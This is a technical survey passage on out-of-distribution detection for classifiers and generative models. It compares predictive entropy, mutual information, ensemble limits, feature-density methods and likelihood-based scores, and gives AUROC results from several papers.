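The main results in OpenOOD v1.5 include the maximum softmax probability but not predictive entropy. The two measures behave similarly for a single network. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier's entropy had an AUROC of 0.862 on CIFAR-100 and 0.884 on SVHN, compared with 0.861 and 0.882 for the maximum probability.

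A closer relative on the benchmark is generalised entropy. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it as

Σ_k p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

where the sum covers only the M most probable labels and γ is between 0 and 1. Such an exponent gives small probabilities more influence than they would have with γ = 1.

*COOkeD* directly tests the entropy of an averaged prediction. It averages the probabilities from an ordinary classifier, CLIP and a second classifier trained on CLIP's image features. The formula for the score is the same as for a Bayesian network, but this isn't one, because the three models have different designs and training data. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues and *COOkeD*.

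| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.898 |
| Neighbour distance in feature space | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH, which alters internal activations | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
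| Entropy of the *COOkeD* average | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.763 | 0.935 |

Entropy-like scores from a single network are competitive on near out-of-distribution images but fall behind on far ones, especially on ImageNet. Averaging three very different models raised the AUROC substantially on CIFAR-100, but on near out-of-distribution images for ImageNet, averaging did no better than the generalised entropy of one network.

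Much of the gain in *COOkeD* probably comes from CLIP, which has learned from a far wider range of images. Averaging three ordinary networks of the same design instead gave a smaller gain. On a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of its training labels wrong, the AUROC rose from 0.779 for one network to 0.811 for three. On a dataset of textures, it rose from 0.812 to 0.833.

Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every dataset. They also ran a harder version of the benchmark, which adds corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of known classes to the test set and counts them as familiar. On ImageNet, the mean AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.806 to 0.666, and that of the *COOkeD* entropy fell from 0.849 to 0.691. Both scores often wrongly flag an unusual picture of a known class, such as a blurred dog, as a new class.

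### How the choice of OOD dataset affects a score

A single OOD dataset can make a poor detector look excellent. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, where a distance-based score called MDSEns had an AUROC of 0.982 on MNIST but 0.423 on Places365, which is worse than chance. The maximum softmax probability was steadier, with AUROCs between 0.761 and 0.792 on the four far-OOD datasets. Testing only on MNIST would have ranked MDSEns above it, which is the wrong order for most other images.

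Flaws in the images can also inflate a detector's score. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular OOD datasets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artefacts. A detector could succeed on them by reacting to the artefacts, even if it couldn't recognise a new class.

Overlap between the datasets instead lowers the measured AUROC. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed CIFAR classes. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on genuine OOD images, but 10% of the supposed OOD images show familiar objects and score like them. The measured AUROC falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905, even though the detector scores the mislabelled images correctly.

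The meanings of "near" and "far" also change between datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, counts Fashion-MNIST as near to MNIST because the images have similar backgrounds, although clothing has little in common with digits. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so the lower scores on the near group are partly a result of how they chose it. On CIFAR-100, where they grouped the datasets by content, the maximum softmax probability did slightly worse on the far images than on the near ones.

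Results also vary by chance between training runs. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, the conventional classifier's AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.034 across runs, compared with 0.005 on CIFAR-100. In some runs, the network confidently assigned house numbers to CIFAR-10 classes. A difference of 0.01 between two methods on SVHN means little unless the researchers trained each method several times.

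### Why most flagged inputs can be false alarms

Many tests use equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, but OOD inputs may be rare in practice. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and an entropy threshold detects 95% of them while flagging 10% of the familiar inputs. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 990 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 9% of the flagged inputs are OOD. In a balanced test, about 90% of the inputs flagged by the same threshold would be OOD.

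If 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flagged inputs to be OOD. The rate for predictive entropy is often much higher. In Raina and Schmah's test, using it to detect 95% of the CIFAR-100 images meant also flagging 53.5% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, with 1% OOD inputs, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would be OOD.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it ignores how common each kind of input is. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) therefore also uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive when OOD inputs are rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. The area under this curve helps only if the test set has a realistic share of OOD inputs.

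A poor generator may produce a much higher share of OOD images. If 3,000 of 10,000 generated images are OOD, the threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate flags 2,850 of them and 700 familiar images, so about 80% of the flagged images are OOD.

### When every generated image counts as OOD

Under OpenOOD's definition, a generated picture of a cat is not OOD for a classifier with a cat class. But *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) treats every generated image as OOD, however realistic, and aims to distinguish such images from photographs.

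The paper's method, WePe, uses DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from natural images without labels. DINOv2 turns an image into a list of features. WePe tests how much these features change when the model's weights change slightly:

1. Compute the image's features with the original weights w, and scale them to length 1.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the weights in the first 19 of the model's 24 blocks, giving w′. Noise in the later blocks can also disrupt the features of natural images.
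3. Compute the features again with w′, and scale them in the same way.
4. Calculate u(x) = 2 − 2 f(x, w′) · f(x, w), and flag the image if u is high.

If the similarity f(x, w′) · f(x, w) falls from 0.99 to 0.90, u rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The same altered copy of the model works for every image, so a test takes only two passes.

WePe's score isn't predictive entropy, because DINOv2 predicts no labels. It measures sensitivity to small weight changes, since the noise doesn't come from a posterior fitted to the training data. Seij and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their score for molecules. The WePe paper offers a proof that this sensitivity is lower for natural images, but the proof assumes that training brings the sensitivity close to zero for those images, so the experiments are better evidence.

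On images from nine ImageNet generators, WePe had a mean AUROC of 0.880, ranging from 0.771 for the diffusion model DiT to 0.942 for BigGAN. On bedroom images, WePe detected a generator's output more easily when it was further from real photographs, as measured by FID with DINOv2 features.

| Bedroom generator | FID | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ADM | 18 | 0.739 |
| StyleGAN | 52 | 0.835 |
| DDPM | 80 | 0.888 |
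| Projected GAN | 133 | 0.953 |

Some relation is expected, because the FID and the detector both use DINOv2. But the pattern suggests that WePe works best on the generators where a detector is least needed. On a collection from 16 text-to-image systems and their variants, its mean accuracy was only 70.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure may be optimistic, because the paper used the threshold that best separated the natural and generated images.

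Fine-tuning DINOv2 on both natural and generated images raised the mean ImageNet AUROC to 0.956, but it removes the advantage of not needing generated examples.

The paper also tested the entropy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the same task. The AUROC was 0.518 for a small network and 0.658 for a much larger one. These were single networks, so averaging over posterior samples might improve the result, but a realistic picture of a dog should still get low entropy.

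WePe also tends to wrongly flag cartoons that no generative model produced, because they differ from the photographs in DINOv2's training data. According to the paper, the difference in uncertainty may shrink as generators improve.

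## Does separating the two parts of entropy make it a reliable signal?

Predictive entropy mixes ambiguity with disagreement between posterior samples. A common remedy is to separate them, using mutual information to detect out-of-distribution inputs and expected entropy to detect ambiguous ones. A filter for generated digits could then discard a meaningless smear but keep a clean figure halfway between a 1 and a 7.

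Separating the two parts of entropy helps only if mutual information is higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones and doesn't rise just because an input is ambiguous. The evidence for this is mixed. Mutual information distinguished Smith and Gal's pixel blends from their decoded blends, which entropy could not do, but it performed much worse than entropy in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 tests.

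### Properties that the two measures lack

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* compares the two measures with properties one would expect them to have, such as epistemic uncertainty being highest when a model has no information.

For a classifier with two labels, let θ be the probability of the first label for some input. One model might have no information about θ and use a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Another might assign probability 1/2 to θ = 0 and 1/2 to θ = 1, which means that the input fully determines the label, but either label is equally likely to be the right one. The table gives the results in bits, so the highest possible value is 1.

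| Belief about θ | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second model reflects more knowledge of θ, since it rules out every value between 0 and 1, yet its mutual information is more than three times as high. The paper accepts that the numbers are correct as information theory. A single label would settle θ for the second model, so mutual information is a sensible guide to which example to label next, but it is a poor measure of lack of knowledge.

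Mutual information depends on a belief's position as well as its width. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 is as wide as one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, but the paper gives their mutual information as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Evaluating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is much smaller than the paper reports.

The paper also wrongly objects that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Spreading the belief this way leaves predictive entropy the same and lowers expected entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information has to rise. In the paper's example, the mean also moves, from 0.7 to 0.5.

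The paper also questions whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a model has seen any data, ideal measures would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If those maximums are equal and aleatoric uncertainty is the difference between total and epistemic, then aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even for a fair coin toss. The paper concludes that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Expected entropy isn't a bound in either direction, because it averages over the model's current beliefs.

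In experiments with computer-drawn shapes, the paper's classifiers learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones. Near-squares are ambiguous, so they should raise expected entropy. They did so for a deep ensemble, but with a Laplace approximation most of the increase was in mutual information. Irregular polygons belong to neither class, so they should raise mutual information. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was in mutual information, while with the ensemble both parts rose. A filter that discards shapes with high mutual information could therefore keep or reject the same near-square, depending on how the engineer approximated the posterior.

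### The two parts rise and fall together

A measure can lack these properties and still rank inputs usefully. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Where the correlation is highest, the two scores put images in almost the same order, so it hardly matters which one a filter uses.

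Some correlation between the two parts is unavoidable. ImageNet contains relatively few images that people find ambiguous, so a model also has less data about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared an epistemic score with disagreement among people who labelled the same photographs, and found rank correlations of up to 0.45. That figure may be too low, because human votes are noisy and often tied. Even with the best available score for each method, most methods had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement. An epistemic score could therefore track human ambiguity almost as well as the scores chosen for that purpose.

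They also tested how well the scores distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones. Expected entropy was almost always better than mutual information. However, this test favours expected entropy, because blur and noise remove details that distinguish one label from another, which makes an image more ambiguous as well as less familiar. Under the narrow definition, a blurred photograph of a dog isn't out-of-distribution, because its class is known.

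Christensen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving three classes out of training and using them as the out-of-distribution images. Expected entropy still often beat mutual information.

Mucsányi and colleagues advise choosing a score by its measured performance on the task rather than by what it is meant to represent. The score also needs testing on the right kind of data, because a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another. When they ranked the methods and scores on detecting corrupted images, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.37.

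The two parts can still respond differently on average. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the CIFAR-10 training set, which made those labels more random. Average expected entropy rose and average mutual information stayed roughly constant, as the remedy requires. But images with higher expected entropy still tended to have higher mutual information, and this relation barely changed. One likely cause is the softmax function, which can give an ambiguous image high mutual information even if the networks' raw scores differ no more than usual.

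Results on tabular data are more favourable. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN, a network that takes labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. It has learned from many synthetic datasets to approximate a Bayesian prediction directly, so it provides no posterior samples. Fortini and colleagues estimate its epistemic uncertainty from how much its prediction changes as they add the labelled rows one at a time.

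The split largely worked as it should. Epistemic uncertainty shrank as the number of rows grew and was highest where rows were sparse, while aleatoric uncertainty dominated where classes overlapped. But the sparse regions lay within the range of the data, so this result doesn't show what happens outside it.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that posterior samples from larger networks often disagree less, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, and dropout networks with 30 passes, varying the layer width and the number of training images. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty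 hole. Accuracy did not drop in the wider networks, so overfitting isn't an obvious explanation.

Mutual information distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers well for wide networks trained on many images. The AUROC was below 0.5 for wide networks trained on few images and for narrow networks trained on many.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation based on averaging. Suppose a very large ensemble classifies the shoe from the earlier example. Half of its networks give (0.99, 0.01) for the labels "1" and "7", and the other half give (0.01, 0.99). We then divide the networks at random into groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each average as one posterior sample.

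| Networks per group | Expected entropy | Mutual information between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 0.669 | 0.024 |

Predictive entropy is 0.693 in every row. The networks disagree as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now inside the groups, where the calculation counts it as expected entropy. With groups of 20, the two parts of the shoe's entropy look like those of an ambiguous digit.

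Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a large network. Its layers combine the outputs of many units, so the network may act as an average of many smaller ones, which Kirsch calls implicit ensembling. Several large networks would then give similar predictions even if their internal parts differ.

The evidence for its effect on detection is mixed. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, and as the groups grew, the AUROC for detecting SVHN slowly fell. In a test on MNIST, however, wider networks had lower mutual information but slightly higher AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST. Splitting large networks into diverse sub-networks recovered some of the missing disagreement, which supports the hypothesis. Kirsch notes that other explanations could also account for the results for wide networks.

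### Values that a small ensemble cannot produce

Christensen and colleagues give an explanation that depends only on the number of posterior samples. They show that a small ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of expected entropy and mutual information, whatever its networks predict. This is true even for values of mutual information below its upper limit, which is log 5 for five networks and at least five labels.

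The restriction is clearest when every network is completely certain. Expected entropy is then zero, and the average prediction depends only on how many networks predict each label. With five networks and two labels, the possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, which give a mutual information of 0, 0.500 and 0.673. Values in between are possible only if at least one network is less than certain, which raises expected entropy.

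Letting only one network be uncertain adds the least expected entropy. Suppose four networks give "1" a probability of 1, and the fifth gives "7" a probability of s and "1" a probability of 1 − s. The expected entropy is then one fifth of the fifth network's entropy.

| s | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Share of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
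| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.065 | 0.406 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |

With two labels, no set of predictions from five networks can have a higher share of mutual information at the same predictive entropy. So when the ensemble as a whole is very confident, most of its predictive entropy must be expected entropy. Both parts also rise as s goes from 0.01 to 0.5, which may explain some of their correlation on confident predictions.

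The fifth network's entropy is at most log 2, so expected entropy along this curve is at most log(2)/N for N networks, or 0.139 for five networks and 0.035 for 20. The same limit holds for the other curves where all but one of the networks are certain and the last splits its probability between two labels. Christensen and colleagues prove, for any number of classes, this limit, the cap on mutual information and the list of possible values at zero expected entropy. They prove that the curves form the true boundary of what an ensemble can produce when there are two classes, but for more classes this is a conjecture supported by simulations.

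They then trained EfficientNet image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As the networks grew, both parts of the entropy shrank, and mutual information's share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Accuracy still improved, as did detection of the three held-out classes.

Implicit ensembling doesn't fully explain these results. In the example with groups, averaging moves uncertainty from mutual information to expected entropy and leaves the total unchanged. In these results both parts fell, so the larger networks must also have become more confident. Christensen and colleagues present the boundary as only one contributor to the collapse.

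### Does a cap on disagreement prevent detection?

Aldomà and colleagues argue that limits of this kind make entropy unsuitable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For an ensemble of M networks, they show that

L ≤ H(p̄) ≤ L + log M, where L = −Σ_y p̄(y) max_m log p_m(y)

For each label y, the formula takes the highest probability that any network gives it. L is the average surprise (negative log) of these probabilities, with each label weighted by its averaged probability p̄(y). For the shoe with four networks, the highest probability is 0.99 for both labels, so L is 0.010 and the upper limit is 1.396. The actual predictive entropy, 0.693, lies between them. With five networks, the interval is log 5, or 1.609, wide for every input. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that mildly and extremely unfamiliar inputs can get similar scores.

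A cap on a score doesn't by itself prevent good ranking. It creates ties only among inputs that reach it, and five networks reach a mutual information of log 5 only if each is certain of a different label. Below the cap, the AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If two digits score 0.001 and 0.002 and two shoes score 0.010 and 0.020, the AUROC is 1. If the digits score 0.2 and 0.5 and the shoes 0.3 and 0.6, the AUROC is only 0.75, even though the scores are much larger. The EfficientNet results fit this, since detection improved while mutual information shrank. Because the scores shrink, however, a threshold chosen for a small network would be too high for a larger one.

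Ranking fails when the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap. Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% SVHN house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but so did many of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Mutual information was not systematically higher on the house numbers.

They also removed the images with the highest scores first and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information gave the worst results, while expected entropy and the maximum softmax probability did better. However, a score could do well in this comparison mainly by finding misclassified photographs rather than house numbers. The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so misclassified photographs made up about 26% of the test images and house numbers only 20%. More accurate networks might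 also disagree less about familiar images, which would reduce the overlap.

Aldomà and colleagues describe confident agreement as a separate failure. If all five networks confidently label a house number "truck", both parts of the entropy are close to zero, so neither raising the cap nor separating the parts would reveal the mistake.

### Larger ensembles

Adding networks to the ensemble loosens the restrictions that Christensen and colleagues describe. In the two-label example, when predictive entropy is 0.014, mutual information can make up at most 22% of it with five networks and at most 42% with 20. In their experiments, larger ensembles detected the held-out classes better, whether the score was expected entropy or mutual information. Mutual information's share also rose, even after a correction for small-sample bias.

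Training and computation grow much faster than the cap. Doubling the cap from log 5 takes 25 networks, which requires five times as much training and as much computation per prediction. The calculation must also use each network's own prediction, because averaging within groups first would hide the disagreement again. If the added networks extrapolate to an unfamiliar image in the same way as the first five, they will agree about it too.

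### Pairwise divergence

Another reply is to measure disagreement differently. Mutual information compares each network with the average. Aldomà and colleagues describe an alternative from Schweighofer and colleagues (2023), who measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the networks with one another. Their measure doesn't assume that the averaged prediction is the same as the true model's. It is the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence:

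(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

The pairwise measure equals mutual information plus the average divergence of p̄ from each network's prediction, so it is never smaller than mutual information. It also has no upper limit. If half the networks give (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.01, 0.99), mutual information is 0.637 and the pairwise measure is 2.25. If the probabilities become 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information rises only to 0.685, close to its limit of 0.693, while the pairwise measure rises to 3.45.

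Gillis and Trappenberg point out that any method that produces posterior samples can be combined with any measure calculated from them, so trying the pairwise measure requires no retraining. But the pairwise measure is sensitive to very small probabilities, and it becomes infinite if one network gives a label a probability of zero and another gives it a positive probability.

The pairwise measure removes the cap, but it still fails when the networks confidently agree, since it is zero whenever they all make the same prediction. Aldomà and colleagues also report that later work by Schweighofer and colleagues found aleatoric scores better than epistemic ones at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

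### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) question the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because, as Aldomà and colleagues summarise their argument, researchers use them for mathematical quantities that are not equivalent. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a view based on decision theory instead.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, take a related approach, defining uncertainty as the expected loss of a prediction. They divide this loss into a part that a clearer input would remove, a part that a better model would remove, and a part that can be avoided only by making no prediction.

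Suppose half of a digit is hidden and the visible half fits a 1 and a 7 equally well. Every network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so expected entropy is 0.693 and mutual information is zero. If the complete image would lead every network to give one label a probability of 0.9, revealing the hidden half would reduce the entropy by 0.368, to 0.325. The usual split counts the whole 0.693 as aleatoric, so it can't show whether asking for a better image would help.

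Vashurin and colleagues tested the three parts on language models, using questions with missing information. On one dataset, the part that a clearer question would remove detected the incomplete questions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the models. Ordinary expected entropy did almost as well, at 0.74 to 0.77. On a second dataset, of naturally ambiguous questions, the same part reached 0.60 to 0.67, while expected entropy was no better than chance. This part can therefore add information, but calculating it requires generating plausible clarifications of each input.

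The new definition still needs good posterior samples. The loss that a better model would avoid depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. Vashurin and colleagues therefore treat each posterior sample's predictions as possible true probabilities and measure how far they are from their average. With logarithmic loss, this gives mutual information again. If every network gives a generated 7 a probability of 0.99 for "1" and 0.01 for "7", the estimated avoidable loss is zero, but the actual loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6. A smear that shows no digit has no correct label, so its actual loss can't be calculated.

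## What can be measured alongside entropy, or instead of it?

A classifier's label probabilities, p(y | x), give the chance of each label once the image is known. How probable the image itself is, p(x), is a separate quantity. The joint distribution, which Aldomà and colleagues want models to represent, is the product of the two:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

Standard training fits only p(y | x), so even a perfect classifier may contain no information about p(x). Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. If the curves are equally common and each has a standard deviation of 1, the best possible classifier behaves as follows.

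| x | Probability of the right-hand curve | Entropy | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.226 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 |

Entropy is highest at 0, where data are common, and almost zero at 5, where there are hardly any. If all the posterior samples had learned the correct probabilities, they would agree everywhere, so mutual information would not flag 5 either, and detecting it would require some other measurement.

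### The density of a network's features

Estimating a density over whole images is difficult, but a classifier already reduces each image to a shorter list of features. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced AmbiguousMNIST, estimates the density of those features with a single network:

1. Train a classifier under a constraint that keeps different images apart in feature space.
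2. Run the training images through it once and record the features z from the last convolutional layer.
3. For each label y, fit a Gaussian q(z | y) using the mean and covariance of that label's features.
4. For a new image, compute q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y), where q(y) is the label's share of the training set. A low value suggests an OOD image.
5. If q(z) is high, use the entropy of the classifier's prediction to judge whether the image is ambiguous.

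DDU doesn't use entropy to detect OOD images because a single network's entropy on them is unpredictable. Suppose an ensemble trained on digits has the same predictive entropy for a shoe and an ambiguous digit, but higher mutual information for the shoe. The average entropy of its networks must then be lower for the shoe, so at least one network has lower entropy for the shoe than for the digit. Used alone, that network's entropy would wrongly rank the digit as more likely to be OOD than the shoe.

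The Gaussians could also supply label probabilities through Bayes' rule, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that the best fit to the features generally doesn't give the best label probabilities, so they keep the softmax layer to measure ambiguity. An earlier method, DUQ, uses one distance both to measure ambiguity and to detect OOD inputs, and an ambiguous image halfway between two class centres can be as far from both as an OOD image is. Valdenegro-Toro also considers DDU much easier to implement.

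### Feature collapse

Feature density fails when the network gives an OOD image the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. This can happen because training doesn't require a classifier to keep information that doesn't help it choose a label. If it recognises a 7 by its top bar and slanted stroke, a shoe with similar edges could get the same features as a 7, and no density estimate based on those features could then separate them.

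The constraint in step 1 is meant to prevent this. It requires distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between images:

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having large effects. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. If g multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the whole layer multiplies them by between 0.5 and 1.5.

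The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such layers, the limits are about 0.001 and 58, so two images could still end up very close together. Even with the constraint, a network with fewer features than pixel values can't keep every pair of images apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) adds that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, can stretch distances, and extends the constraint to cover it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes feature collapse as a challenge for single-network methods.

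Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with an ordinary network and an ensemble of five, all trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

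DDU roughly matched the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. It did much worse when trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a difficult OOD set of images from other classes. Its AUROC there was 0.594 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.507 for a single network's entropy and 0.555 for the mutual information of three networks. DDU's AUROC was only 0.517 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

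A test on clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothing shows why entropy and feature density complement each other. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took almost any value on clothing. Feature density separated clothing from both kinds of digits, which had similar densities. In two older kinds of network that lacked the constraint, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

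A related approach computes entropy from a network's internal codes instead of its labels. Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, ran driving images through a network 32 times with dropout and measured how much each internal variable changed between runs. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.946 for images from dirty cameras, compared with 0.769 for a distance-based score. However, the validation set had only 120 images, and the detector needed labelled examples of dirty images for training.

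### Why foreign images can have higher likelihood

Some generative models can compute p(x) for an image directly, but they can assign a higher likelihood to OOD images than to in-distribution ones, so a low p(x) is not a reliable OOD flag. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for Glow, a model that turns images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on SVHN house numbers, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

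Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way, as did Glow when trained on images of clothing and tested on MNIST digits. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the higher likelihood of house numbers by comparing the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution. The derivation is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but its prediction holds for other pairs of datasets, and making images greyer raised their likelihood.

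The same thing happens with a model that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, an image's log-likelihood is −½‖x‖², which averages −1,536. Foreign images with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 average −768, so their likelihood is much higher. The most likely image has every pixel at 0, yet the model would practically never generate it. Nearly all its samples lie about √3,072, or 55, units from the centre, because there are so many more images at that distance that they outweigh the higher density at the centre.

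*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so an unusually high likelihood is suspicious too. In the Gaussian example, the training images' log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 39, so a gap of 768 would be easy to detect. The test detected several of the difficult dataset pairs, but it can't distinguish familiar images from foreign ones when their likelihoods are similar.

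This is a serious problem for screening generated images, because many failed images are smooth or blurred. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the problem as most common on "simpler" images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) calls likelihood a poor indicator of sample quality.

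### Disagreement among decoders

Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, because all five preferred house numbers. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure instead how much such models disagree. They use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a distribution over codes, and draw M posterior samples of the decoder's weights. If p(x | θ_m) is the likelihood of image x under sample m, the score is

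D(x) = 1 / Σ_m w_m², where w_m = p(x | θ_m) / Σ_k p(x | θ_k)

D equals M when all samples give the image the same likelihood, and approaches 1 when one sample gives it a far higher likelihood than the rest. A low D therefore suggests an OOD image. With five samples, D is 5 if the likelihoods are equal, but only 1.4 if one log-likelihood is 3 higher than the other four. Adding the same amount to every log-likelihood leaves D unchanged, so a plain grey image doesn't get a higher D just because all the samples give it a high likelihood.

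They tried sampling only the decoder's weights and sampling the encoder's as well. The AUROCs below are for the version that samples both.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.482 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.395 | 0.814 |
| Eight clothing classes | The other two | 0.565 | 0.482 | 0.683 |

Disagreement was clearly the best score, but it was weak on new classes of clothing, which most resemble the training data. The SVHN test also reverses Nalisnick and colleagues' hardest case, where the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers are out of distribution. As with a classifier, the score fails if all the posterior samples make the same mistake.

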